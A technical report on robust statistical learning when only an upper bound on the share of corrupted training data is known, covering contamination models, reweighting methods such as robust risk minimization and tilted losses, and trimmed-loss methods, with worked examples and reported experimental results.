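# Learning from data when only an upper bound on the corrupted share is known

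## What a bound on the corrupted share says about the data

Robust learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that deals with fitting models to data that is partly wrong. A sensor may drift, an annotator may mislabel a batch of images, or someone may plant false records. The person training the model rarely knows which examples are bad or how many there are, but can often give an upper bound, such as one example in ten. Let ε be the corrupted share, which is the true, unknown fraction of bad examples, and let ε̃ be the user's bound, which the user hopes is at least ε. One family of methods requires only ε̃.

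### Why one bad value is enough

In most problems, each training example pairs features x, such as the pixels of a scan, with a label or response y, such as the diagnosis. The loss of a model θ on an example is a number that grows with the size of the model's mistake. The aim is to find a model with low risk, which is the expected loss on clean data. We can't compute the risk because we don't know the distribution of clean data. The usual substitute is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, weighting every example equally.

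Suppose the task is to estimate a single number θ from 100 readings, with the squared difference between reading and θ as the loss. ERM then returns the mean, since that value has the lowest average loss. If all 100 readings are 0, ERM returns 0. If one reading becomes 1,000, ERM returns 1,000/100 = 10, and the squared error on a clean reading rises from 0 to 100. This error can grow without limit, since a bad reading of 1,000,000 would move the estimate to 10,000. The median (the middle reading in sorted order) stays at 0 in each case, and would do so even with 49 bad readings.

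Fitted lines fail in the same way. *Robust Risk Minimization for Statistical Learning* (Osama, Zachariah and Stoica, 2019) gives a regression example in which the corrupted points are moved further and further from the clean ones. The correct line's average loss rises with that distance. Eventually a tilted line that is wrong for the clean data has a lower average loss, so ERM picks it.

The old remedy of deleting whatever looks odd has risks. Hampel (2001), in *Robust statistics*, noted that the most common rejection rule can barely detect one distant outlier among 10 observations, because the outlier inflates the measure of spread that the rule uses to judge it. Some outliers are genuine and may be the most informative points in the sample. If a surveyor's marker seems to have jumped, someone may have made a mistake, or the ground may have moved.

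Statisticians measure resistance to bad values by the breakdown point, the largest corrupted share at which an estimator's error stays bounded. It is 0 for the mean and one half for the median. The idea dates from Frank Hampel's 1968 thesis and was published in Hampel (1971), *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*. Hampel (2005) credited a 1967 notion of Hodges, the "tolerance of extreme values", as the inspiration. A high breakdown point guarantees little by itself. When the corrupted share is just under one half, the median is certain only to lie within the range of the good readings, which may be wide.

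### What the adversary may do

A bound such as "at most 10% corrupted" means little unless we also know what a corrupted example can look like and who chooses it. Theorists usually assume an adversary chooses the corrupted examples, even when the real cause is carelessness, because a guarantee against the worst case also covers accidental errors.

The mildest model has no adversary. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied random label errors, where each label flips independently with the same probability, below one half, and the features stay correct. Given more data, many efficient learning algorithms can still reach any desired accuracy.

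Label errors may also occur at different rates in different classes while remaining independent of the features within each class. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of training a detector to tell neutrons from gamma rays, which requires labelled pulses of each. A strong gamma source gives nearly pure gamma pulses, but the fission events that emit neutrons also emit gamma rays, so about half of the pulses labelled "neutron" may be gamma rays, even though the pulses themselves are recorded correctly.

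Both are forms of label-only corruption, in which labels or responses may be wrong but features are intact. Label-only corruption also has a hostile version, in which an adversary reads the entire sample and chooses which labels to change.

Mixture contamination, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, allows wrong features too. Every example comes from the distribution

p = (1 − ε)P + εQ,

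where P is the clean distribution and Q is anything at all. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, spelled out what this permits: the adversary may know P and the learning method when choosing Q, but must choose before anyone draws the sample. The number of bad examples is itself random. With 1,000 draws and ε = 10% it averages 100 and typically strays from that by about ten.

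In computer science, the problem grew out of "probably approximately correct" learning, which Leslie Valiant defined in 1984. In this model, a learner must, with high probability, return a classifier with small error. The number of examples it needs depends on the VC dimension of the set of candidate classifiers, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. The model assumed perfect labels, and in 1985 Valiant added malicious noise. Examples arrive one at a time, and for each one, with probability ε, an adversary chooses both the features and the label. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the modern form of this definition. The adversary controls the content of the corrupted examples but not which examples are corrupted.

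*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999; full version 2002) removed that last restriction. Its adversary sees the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to overwrite. Other authors call this strong or bounded contamination; the rest of this report uses the term replacement contamination.

| Model | What the adversary sees first | Which clean examples disappear | Features |
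|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | no adversary | none | intact |
| Label errors at a separate rate for each class | no adversary | none | intact |
| Hostile label changes | the whole sample | none, but the adversary picks the labels to change | intact |
| Mixture contamination | the clean distribution and the method, never the sample | a random share | may be wrong |
| Malicious noise | at most the examples drawn so far | a random share | may be wrong |
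| Replacement contamination | the whole sample | those the adversary picks | may be wrong |

An adversary can do much more damage if it can choose which clean examples disappear. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a rare disease, and ε is 5%. A malicious adversary gets about 50 slots at random, and only two or three of them will have held a diseased scan. A replacement adversary can overwrite all 50 diseased scans, leaving no genuine case of the disease in the training set.

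How much an adversary gains from seeing the sample depends on the learner's task. Canonne and colleagues report that estimating the mean of a normal distribution requires the same order of examples whether or not the adversary sees the sample. But testing whether that mean is zero can require strictly more data if the adversary has seen the sample, over a wide range of settings. Keeping training data secret would then be a partial defence against planted examples.

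*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares malicious noise with replacement contamination for algorithms that must run in reasonable time. If the algorithm has to work for every distribution of inputs, tolerance of malicious noise at a given rate implies tolerance of replacement contamination at the same rate, with some loss of accuracy. If the input distribution is fixed in advance, this no longer holds. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are problems in which efficient algorithms can withstand malicious noise at some rate but not replacement contamination at a hundredth of that rate, or at any smaller fraction one chooses. A claim that an algorithm tolerates 5% corruption therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which model it refers to.

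### Why nobody can read the share off the data

When the corruption can be anything, ε cannot be estimated from the data, however large the sample, so the bound is still needed.

A product has 1,000 reviews, 500 favourable and 500 unfavourable, and an unknown number are fake. If none are fake, half of the genuine customers liked the product. If 100 are fake, the share could be as low as 400 of 900 (44.4%), when all the fakes are favourable, or as high as 500 of 900 (55.6%), when all are unfavourable. If 200 are fake, it could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. The 1,000 reviews are identical in all these cases, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish between the cases.

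The general argument takes one line of algebra. Suppose the data follow p = (1 − ε)P + εQ, and pick any larger share ε′ below 1. Define a new corrupting distribution

Q′ = [(ε′ − ε)P + εQ] / ε′.

Then (1 − ε′)P + ε′Q′ is again p, but some clean examples now count as corruption that looks clean. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) uses the same construction for a related problem, estimating how much of one known distribution is present in another. Luo and Gao (2024) conclude in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* that, for mixture contamination of a normal distribution, ε is not identifiable if Q is unrestricted.

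Data can sometimes provide a lower bound on ε. Suppose we knew that 60% of genuine customers like the product. If half of the 1,000 reviews are favourable, at most 833 can be genuine (500 favourable, 333 not), so at least 167 are fake. But there could also be 300 fakes, or 500. Even with a separate sample of clean data, according to *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026), the two samples together determine only the largest clean share compatible with them, unless further assumptions are made. An upper bound on ε therefore has to come from somewhere other than the training data.

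Further assumptions can restore a unique answer. When each class has its own rate of label errors, Blanchard and colleagues found two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for this. The first is that the fraction of wrong labels among examples labelled 0 and the fraction among those labelled 1 sum to less than one. Otherwise, swapping the class names and adjusting the rates would fit the data equally well. The second is that neither clean class is a mixture containing some of the other. The unique solution then attributes as much of the overlap between the observed classes to label noise as the data allow.

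It is hard to know whether the second condition holds in a given problem, because it concerns the clean distributions, which nobody observes. The 2026 work on unlabeled mixtures classes conditions of this kind as assumptions that can't be tested directly from the data. Estimating the noise rates therefore means relying on an unverifiable condition instead of an unverifiable number. This may be worthwhile when the physics of a detector supports the condition, and unwise when an adversary is choosing the errors.

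### A bound is easier to supply, up to one half

Huber's 1964 analysis treated ε as a known number. In practice almost no one has that number, and a method that needs it exactly can go wrong if the value supplied is too high or too low. An upper bound fails only if the true share exceeds it. The algebra above shows that 10% contamination can produce every distribution that 3% contamination can, so whatever a method guarantees for 10% also holds for 3%. Someone who assumes that at most 10% of the reviews are fake concludes that between 44.4% and 55.6% of genuine customers were pleased. If the real share of fakes is 3%, this range is wider than necessary but still correct.

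An upper bound on ε can come from experience with similar data. Hampel put gross errors at between 1% and 10% of routine scientific data, and easily above 20% in fields such as medicine. Osama and colleagues rely on figures of this sort when they say that a user can typically bound ε. For label errors, a spot check is better. If someone rechecks 200 labels drawn at random and finds 10 wrong, a standard 95% confidence interval for the error rate has an upper limit of about 9%. The recheck adds information that the training set lacks, so the argument that ε cannot be identified from the training set alone does not apply. However, the checker must be able to recognise a bad example, and may well miss one that somebody built to pass inspection.

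A bound of one half or more is useless if the corruption may be arbitrary and the method must return a single answer. If 500 of the reviews in the earlier example may be fake, every genuine customer could have been delighted and every fake hostile, or the reverse. The range then widens from between 44.4% and 55.6% to between 0% and 100%.

*Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model* (2015) gives the general version in terms of total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Under mixture contamination, no method can tell apart two clean distributions whose distance is at most ε/(1 − ε). When ε is 10%, this limit is 0.111, the width of the range for the reviews. When ε is one half, the limit is 1, the largest possible distance, so no method can tell any two clean distributions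 apart.

Replacement contamination reaches the same limit, but the uncertainty grows faster. If the adversary chose 100 reviews and overwrote them, the original 1,000 may have held anywhere from 400 to 600 favourable ones, so the range at 10% is 20 points wide instead of 11. Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, worked out how estimation of a normal mean deteriorates as ε approaches one half. An adversary who may change k of N examples can make the problem at least as hard, up to a constant factor, as learning from N − 2k clean ones. For 1,000 examples, N − 2k is 800 when 100 are corrupted and 20 when 490 are. A second part of the error does not shrink with more data, and it grows without limit as ε approaches one half.

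Learning can still be possible when the bound is one half or more, if we accept a weaker result or make stronger assumptions. In list-decodable learning, the method returns a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. The conditions of Blanchard and colleagues allow most labels in one class to be wrong, provided the other class is clean enough to compensate. But if the corruption is arbitrary and the method must return a single answer, ε̃ must be below one half. The methods that accept such a bound differ mainly in where they apply it.

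Some methods, such as the robust risk minimization of Osama and colleagues, give less weight to examples with higher loss, and the bound ε̃ limits how uneven the weights can become. Others keep the usual training procedure but replace the averages inside it with estimates that a minority of extreme values cannot shift far. If the errors affect only the labels and follow a pattern, one can model the noise, estimate its rates and correct for them. Some methods need no bound at all. The median, for example, can be computed without assuming how many of the readings are bad.

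## Learning a weight for every example

Osama and colleagues designed robust risk minimization because other robust methods had settings that users could not choose sensibly. Some of those methods need the true ε, and others need a threshold. Huber's loss, for example, grows quadratically for errors below a cut-off and linearly for errors above it, and the user has to choose the cut-off.

Such a cut-off has units, so it changes if someone records distances in centimetres instead of metres. A bound such as "at most 10% of the examples are bad" stays the same, and it means the same thing in regression, classification and density estimation.

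### A limit on uneven weights

ERM gives each of n examples the weight 1/n. Robust risk minimization lets the weights vary and chooses them together with the model:

minimize π₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + πₙℓₙ(θ) over θ and π,

subject to H(π) ≥ ln[(1 − ε̃)n].

Here ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss of model θ on example i, and the weights πᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. Their entropy, H(π) = −Σ πᵢ ln πᵢ, measures how evenly the weight is spread. Without the entropy constraint the problem would be pointless, since one could put all the weight on a single example and fit it perfectly.

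If m examples share the weight equally and the rest get none, the entropy H is ln m. We can therefore treat e^H as an effective sample size, meaning the number of equally weighted examples that would have the same entropy. With 1,000 examples and a bound of 10%, the effective size must be at least 900.

If the bound is valid, at least 900 of those examples are clean, though under mixture contamination the number can vary by chance. Equal weights on the clean examples and zero on the rest then satisfy the constraint, so the ideal weights are among the candidates. With ε̃ = 0, only equal weights qualify and the method reduces to ERM. The bound can't be too large for the data, because fitting a model with d parameters generally requires an effective size of at least d.

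### Weights that fall exponentially with the loss

For a fixed model the losses are just numbers, and we can find the best weights by calculus. The Lagrangian combines the weighted loss with the two constraints:

L = Σ πᵢℓᵢ + λ(ln[(1 − ε̃)n] − H(π)) + ν(Σ πᵢ − 1).

The multiplier λ enforces the entropy limit and ν makes the weights sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to πᵢ to zero gives

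ℓᵢ + λ(ln πᵢ + 1) + ν = 0,

and therefore

πᵢ = exp(−ℓᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ exp(−ℓⱼ/λ).

This is a true minimum, because the weighted loss is linear in the weights and the set of permitted weights is convex. A larger λ makes the weights more even, so a one-dimensional search can find the λ at which the entropy equals ln[(1 − ε̃)n], and the user doesn't have to choose it.

Suppose five examples have losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 10.

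| Loss | Weight under ERM | Weight with ε̃ = 0.2 (λ ≈ 1.50) | Weight with ε̃ = 0.4 (λ ≈ 0.13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.275 | 0.56 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.258 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.241 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.225 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 0.00 |

With a bound of 0.2, the effective size must be 4. The outlier loses almost all its weight, and the other four examples keep nearly equal weights. If the outlier's loss rises from 10 to 1,000 while the other losses stay the same, λ rises to about 67 and the outlier's weight falls below one ten-millionth. Its contribution to the weighted loss falls from about 0.004 to less than 0.0001, whereas under ERM it would grow a hundredfold.

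With a bound of 0.4, the effective size need only be 3. There is no second outlier to remove, so the weights instead exaggerate small differences in loss among the four ordinary examples. The one with loss 0.4 now has about a tenth of the weight of the one with loss 0.1. A loose bound therefore gives very little weight to clean examples that are hard to fit, such as members of a rare group.

### Alternating between model and weights

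Finding the best model and the best weights at once is hard, but each is easy when the other is fixed. The algorithm of Osama and colleagues therefore alternates:

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Fit the model to the weighted data.
3. Compute every example's loss under the new model, and from these losses compute new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model stops changing.

The first fit is ordinary ERM. Each later step minimizes the weighted loss over either the model or the weights, so none of them can raise it.

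Suppose we want the mean of five readings, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, where the last is wrong and ε̃ is 0.2. The first estimate is the plain mean, 6. The squared errors are 25, 16, 9, 4 and 196, and the new weights are about 0.19, 0.23, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.003. The weighted mean is 2.76. The next round gives 2.52, and the one after gives 2.50, which is the mean of the four good readings.

Step 2 is a weighted version of the user's existing training procedure, so the method applies widely. In linear regression, it is weighted least squares, which has an exact formula. In principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, it takes the leading eigenvector of a weighted covariance matrix. The final weights are also useful because a user can inspect the examples whose weight is close to zero.

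### How well it worked

Osama and colleagues compared their method with ERM and with Sever, a 2019 method by Diakonikolas and colleagues that removes examples whose gradients look extreme. They gave Sever ε̃ in place of ε and kept the threshold settings from the original Sever experiments. They repeated each comparison in the four simulated tasks on 100 random datasets.

| Task | Training examples (n) | ε | ε̃ | Result for robust risk minimization |
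|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 10 features | 40 | 20% | 40% | error lower than ERM's by almost half; Sever similar |
| Logistic regression, 2 features | 100 | 5% | 30% | boundary closer to the true one than with ERM or Sever |
| PCA, 2 dimensions | 40 | 20% | 40% | direction more accurate than with ERM or Sever |
| Covariance estimation, 2 dimensions | 50 | 20% | 30% | stable, while Sever's average error was too large to plot |
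| Breast cancer diagnosis, 9 features | 409 | about 10% | 15% | accuracy 91.24%, against 89.42% for both ERM and Sever |

In the linear regression task, robust risk minimization and Sever both cut ERM's error by almost half. The corrupted responses were scattered symmetrically around the correct values, with tails so heavy that their variance is infinite. When the researchers varied ε from 0 to 40% and kept ε̃ at 40%, the two methods again performed alike, and so did Huber's loss. The covariance task also used heavy-tailed noise centred on the right answer. The corruption in the logistic regression task most resembled an attack, with a tight cluster of about five points, all labelled 0, to one side of the clean data. ERM and Sever both shifted the boundary towards the cluster, while robust risk minimization barely moved it.

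For the breast cancer data, the researchers relabelled 40 malignant training cases as benign. The test set had 274 cases, 97 of them malignant. ERM missed 28 malignant cases with one false alarm, Sever missed 26 with three, and robust risk minimization missed 21 with three. Robust risk minimization therefore misclassified five fewer patients than either of the others, on a single split of the data. If the training set had the same mix of cases as the test set, the 40 changed labels were about 28% of its malignant cases, so a corrupted share of 10% overall can mean a much higher share in one class.

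These tests are small. No model had more than about ten parameters, and four of the five training sets had 100 examples or fewer. The tests show that the method can work when the bound ε̃ is well above the true share ε, even six times as high in the logistic regression, but none of them used a bound below the true share.

*Robust Localization in Wireless Networks from Corrupted Signals* (Osama, Zachariah and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to a harder kind of model. A radio device can calculate its position from signal travel times, but a signal that bounces off a wall arrives late. In simulations with 100 measurements, 15% were corrupted by a delay of 75 nanoseconds, in which light travels about 22 metres. Ordinary timing errors were about 3 nanoseconds. With ε̃ set to 20%, the method located the device much more accurately than ordinary least squares under each of three timing schemes.

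In one of these schemes the problem has a linear form, so Huber's method applies directly, and robust risk minimization performed almost as well. For the other two, which have no linear form, robust risk minimization needed only a different formula for the expected arrival times. With ε̃ at 50%, treating every weight below 0.00001 as a sign of corruption caught the late signals with few false alarms.

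### What the theory leaves open

Osama and colleagues show that if the set of possible models is closed and convex, their algorithm converges to a critical point, where no small change to the model or the weights gives a first-order improvement. A critical point may not be the best solution. The result also doesn't cover their own PCA task, because the possible models there are unit vectors, which don't form a convex set.

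For example, suppose we fit y = θx to four clean points on the line y = x, at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and one corrupted point at x = 100, y = 0. We set ε̃ = 0.2, the true corrupted share. The best solution is θ = 1, with a quarter of the weight on each clean point and a weighted loss of zero. But the first fit is ERM, and the distant point pulls it to θ ≈ 0.003. The corrupted point then has a loss of 0.09, while the clean points have losses from 0.99 to 15.9, so the corrupted point receives the largest weight. The same thing happens in every later round, so θ never rises above 0.01. Restarting from several different models might fix this, but the published algorithm always starts from equal weights.

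The 2019 preprint also gives no bound on the risk of the chosen model, even if the algorithm finds the best solution. It argues that the method is robust because leaving out the corrupted examples lowers the correct model's average loss. That is true of corrupted examples that the correct model fits badly, but a wrong model may achieve an even lower loss by keeping the corrupted examples and leaving out clean ones.

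Suppose six clean readings are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and someone adds four false readings of 6. The clean mean is 3.5, and ε is 40%. ERM returns 4.5. With ε̃ also at 40%, robust risk minimization starts from 4.5, gives more weight to nearby readings, and moves up to about 5.9. The five identical readings of 6 fit together better than the clean readings do, so the low clean readings end up with almost no weight. The median is also too high, at 5.5, but robust risk minimization is further from the clean mean than ERM even though the bound is valid.

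The example bears on a dispute about whether such methods should be called robust. Distributionally robust optimization chooses the weights that make the loss as high as possible within some limit, and finds the model that does best under those weights. Robust risk minimization instead chooses the weights that make the loss as low as possible. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) calls this kind of optimistic formulation "antithetical to a robust formulation" and notes that its defenders argue for it indirectly, by comparing it with established robust estimators.

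*Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) is more favourable. It describes correcting the sample optimistically and then fitting a model as a sensible strategy, and gives one case where this attains the smallest possible worst-case error. It leaves open how far that result extends, and notes that the optimization problem is typically non-convex. Each view seems right for a different kind of data. Optimistic correction works when errors are scattered, because no wrong model fits them all, but it can fail badly when someone has planted errors that agree with each other.

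The preprint also contains a mistake that matters to anyone writing their own code. After substituting the optimal weights into the problem, Osama and colleagues describe it as equivalent to minimizing Σ exp(−ℓᵢ/λ)ℓᵢ over θ. The correct expression divides this sum by Σ exp(−ℓᵢ/λ), which also depends on θ. Without the division, terrible models score well, because exp(−ℓ/λ)ℓ approaches zero as the loss ℓ grows. For the readings 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, an estimate of one million would look almost perfect. The alternating algorithm avoids the mistake because it rescales the weights in every round.

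### Fixing λ instead of the bound

Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, studied an objective that produces the same exponential weights and keeps the normalizing factor. For a fixed λ, their method minimizes

−λ ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−ℓᵢ/λ)].

The gradient of this expression is a weighted average of the examples' gradients, with weights proportional to exp(−ℓᵢ/λ). Minimizing the expression is equivalent to minimizing the weighted loss plus λ times the difference between the maximum entropy, ln n, and the weights' entropy. The method approaches ERM as λ grows, and fits only the example with the lowest loss as λ shrinks to zero.

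This version is easy to compute. The objective is smooth when the losses are, and in the case studies of Li and colleagues training took at most two to three times as long as ERM. But the user must now choose λ, which has the same units as the loss and no direct connection to the corrupted share. In the table of five losses, raising the bound from 0.2 to 0.4 changed λ by a factor of more than ten, and other losses would have given different values.

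A fixed λ also makes the theory easier. In *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2024) bounded the gap between the tilted loss on the training data and the risk, even for unbounded losses. If the average squared loss is finite, the gap shrinks as 1/√n when the data are clean. They also derived guarantees for training data with outliers and used their bounds to help choose the tilt. These results don't carry over directly to robust risk minimization, where λ changes with the model and the data.

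### Neural networks and real label errors

Kumar and Amid (2021), in *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise*, applied nearly the same weights to neural networks. They limited the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the weights from equal weights, which is ln n − H(π). The entropy limit in robust risk minimization is therefore equivalent to a KL limit of −ln(1 − ε̃), or about 0.22 when the bound on the corrupted share is 20%.

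Kumar and Amid computed the weights within each mini-batch, the small group of examples used for one training step, which avoids storing a weight for every example. However, a value of ε̃ that is a valid bound for the whole dataset can be too low for a single batch. If 10% of the data are corrupted, batches of 100 will average ten bad examples, but one can easily contain 13 or more. Kumar and Amid instead tuned λ on held-out data with the same rate of label errors.

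Large networks can eventually memorize wrong labels. A corrupted example then no longer has a high loss, so weighting cannot separate it from the clean examples. In a small demonstration with 30% of labels flipped, Kumar and Amid introduced the weights at the sixth pass through the data, before the network had fitted the errors. A network trained without the weights had overfitted by the twentieth pass.

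Their main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. With 40% of labels flipped at random, the KL weights raised accuracy on clean test images from 78.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.3% to 60.5% on CIFAR-100. With no flipped labels, the weights lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Even with 80% flipped, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 36.9% to 43.1%. This is consistent with the limit of one half for arbitrary corruption, because the correct label remains the most common one when flips are spread evenly over nine wrong classes.

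The gains almost vanished on Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs whose label errors arose naturally. Standard training reached 70.3%, a close variant of the KL weights reached 70.5%, and the best version, which also reweighted the class labels, reached 70.8%. Kumar and Amid claimed no significant improvement for any method they compared. Real label errors are often systematic, as when annotators keep confusing two similar garments, and a network can learn a consistent mistake as easily as a correct rule. This may explain the small gains, but the experiment did not test it.

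Separate work in optimization theory led to a similar procedure. *Rockafellian Relaxation and Stochastic Optimization under Perturbations* (2022) treats the equal weights of ERM as an incorrect version of the ideal weights, which are zero on corrupted examples and equal on the rest. It then alternates between searching for better weights and searching for a better model. Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024) developed this into a training method for neural networks in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*. They abbreviate the method as RRM, the same initials as robust risk minimization, and report that it helps against heavy label errors and adversarially altered inputs in image classification and text sentiment analysis.

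### Replacing entropy with a cap

We can also stop the weights from concentrating on a few examples by replacing the entropy limit with a cap of 1/[(1 − ε̃)n] on each weight. The weighted loss is then lowest when the best-fitting examples get the maximum weight and the rest get zero. For the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 10, a bound of 0.2 gives the first four examples a weight of 0.25 each. With a bound of 0.4, the first three get a third each and the fourth gets zero, whereas exponential weights would give it 0.06.

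*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) uses caps of this kind in models that predict the time until an event, such as a death or a machine failure. It adds a second step to protect clean examples that are hard to fit. After discarding the examples with the highest losses, the method puts all the weight on the worst-fitting part of those that remain. If that part is half, then in the example with a bound of 0.2, the examples with losses of 0.3 and 0.4 each get a weight of one half, and the two easiest get none. The method therefore favors hard examples over easy ones among those it keeps, but a clean example discarded in the first step still has no influence on the model.

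## Discarding the examples with the highest loss

Capping the weights leads to a method that statisticians have used in regression since the 1980s. Ordinary least squares chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared residuals, where a residual is the gap between an observed response and the fitted one. In 1984 Peter Rousseeuw proposed least trimmed squares, which adds up only the h smallest squared residuals, with h at least half of n. The same idea works with any loss, and the trimmed loss is the average over only the best-fitting share of the examples. Zuo (2022) notes in *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* that the idea is simple but the estimate is hard to compute, because no formula gives it directly.

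### Why a cap amounts to deletion

For a fixed model and a cap of 1/[(1 − ε̃)n], moving weight from any example to one with a lower loss that is still below the cap reduces the weighted loss. The examples with the lowest losses therefore fill up first. When (1 − ε̃)n is a whole number h, the minimum is

(ℓ₍₁₎ + ℓ₍₂₎ + … + ℓ₍ₕ₎) / h,

where ℓ₍₁₎ ≤ ℓ₍₂₎ ≤ … are the sorted losses. This is the trimmed loss. When (1 − ε̃)n is not whole, one example at the boundary gets what is left over. With five examples and a bound of 0.3, three get a weight of 0.286 and the fourth gets 0.143.

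For the losses 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 10 and a bound of 0.2, the trimmed loss is 1.0/4 = 0.25. The entropy weights of the previous section give 0.245, because they put more weight on the example with loss 0.1 than on the one with loss 0.4, while trimming weights the four equally. Entropy weights can never give a higher value than trimming, because weights of at most 1/h always have an entropy of at least ln h and therefore satisfy the entropy limit too. A drawback of trimming is that a tiny rise in the loss of an example just inside the boundary can reduce its weight from full to zero.

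### Why the best subset is hard to find

Fitting a line to a given subset is easy, but there are many subsets. With 100 examples and a bound of 10%, there are about 17 trillion possible subsets of 90. For squared error, the average loss on each subset is a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the line's parameters. The trimmed loss at any setting of the parameters is the smallest of these averages, so it can have many local minima.

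If the data are single numbers and the loss is squared error, the best h readings are always consecutive in sorted order, so we need to compare only n − h + 1 groups. This shortcut fails for points with many coordinates. Maurer, Paudice and colleagues (2021) proved in *Robust Unsupervised Learning via L-Statistic Minimization* that finding even a single centre with the lowest trimmed loss is then NP-hard, although without trimming that centre is just the mean. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

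Computing trimmed regression exactly is also NP-hard, and in 2009 *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* still described it as possible only for small problems.

The 2009 paper lists fast exact methods only for regression with a single feature. Exact solvers have since improved. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026), in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, say earlier solvers could handle at most about 100 examples and 10 features. Their solver rules out whole groups of subsets at once. On simulated data with 5,000 examples and 20 features, it came within 1% of the optimum in a minute, which no competing method did in an hour.

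Meng and colleagues solve a version in which the user sets a penalty μ for each discarded example instead of the share to discard. For a residual r, the loss becomes the smaller of r²/2 and μ, so examples whose residuals exceed √(2μ) in absolute value don't affect the fit. With n examples and p features, the search can take up to about n^(p+1) steps, which is too many for models with thousands of parameters. Most users therefore rely on approximate methods such as FAST-LTS. These are fast, but their answer may be far from the optimum, and the statistical guarantees for least trimmed squares apply only to the optimum.

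### Alternating between selection and fitting

*Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (Shen and Sanghavi, 2018) proposed an approximate method that works with almost any model. Each round keeps the (1 − ε̃)n examples with the lowest loss and refits the model to those alone. An example discarded in one round can return in the next if the new model fits it better. The method is the same as the alternating algorithm of Osama and colleagues, except that it keeps or discards each example instead of using exponential weights.

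Shen and Sanghavi's main theorem concerns linear regression in which some responses are arbitrary but all features are intact. Clean responses equal the true linear function plus random noise of typical size σ. The clean share must exceed a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, and the method must keep fewer examples than there are clean ones. The number of examples must be at least of order d ln d for d features, and every large subset must contain enough variety to determine the parameters. If Dₜ is the distance between the fitted and true parameters after round t, then with high probability

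Dₜ₊₁ ≤ κDₜ + c₁√κ σ + c₂ξσ/n, with κ ≤ 1/2.

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and ξ grows more slowly than n. The proof pairs each corrupted example that the method keeps with a clean example that it discarded, whose loss was at least as high. This pairing is possible because the method keeps fewer examples than there are clean ones. A clean example's loss comes only from noise and the current error in the parameters, so a corrupted response that the method keeps can't be much further from the fitted line than those two would explain. This limits the damage it can do.

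Without noise, the distance at least halves in every round, so it falls from 8 to below 0.01 in ten rounds. If the corrupted responses are random instead of arbitrary, κ shrinks as the fit improves, and convergence speeds up.

With noise, the last term vanishes as n grows, but the middle one remains. Setting κ to 1/2 and solving D = D/2 + c₁σ/√2 gives D = √2c₁σ, so the error bound levels off at a multiple of the noise level σ, however much data there is. In simulations with 100 features and σ = 1, Shen and Sanghavi found that the actual error also stopped falling as the sample grew, while a fit to the clean examples alone kept improving. With σ = 0.1, the two fits stayed close up to about 25,000 examples.

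A simpler task shows how this happens. Suppose genuine readings are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so their true mean is 0, and a tenth of the data are false readings of 0.8. The mean of all the data is 0.08. Discarding the 10% of readings furthest from this estimate removes mostly genuine low readings, which moves the estimate up to about 0.16. In later rounds the estimate settles near 0.19, so its error is more than twice that of the plain mean. A larger sample would not reduce this error.

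### Results with wrong labels

For neural networks, the method relies on the observation that networks tend to fit correctly labelled examples before wrongly labelled ones. Shen and Sanghavi therefore cut training short in each of the first four rounds and trained fully in the last four. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with random label errors, which were spread over all the wrong classes, and with systematic errors, which gave every mislabelled image of a class the same wrong label. They set the share of examples to keep at five percentage points below the true clean share.

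| Correct labels | Kind of error | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, iterative trimming | Accuracy, clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | systematic | 62.03% | 81.01% | 90.14% |
| 80% | systematic | 80.17% | 89.34% | 91.33% |
| 30% | random | 49.58% | 64.74% | 85.78% |
| 50% | random | 64.74% | 82.51% | 89.26% |
| 90% | random | 86.13% | 90.33% | 91.74% |

When 60% of the labels were correct and the errors were systematic, trimming recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the errors. But on a small sample of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, trimming made no difference when at least 70% of the labels were correct and the errors were random.

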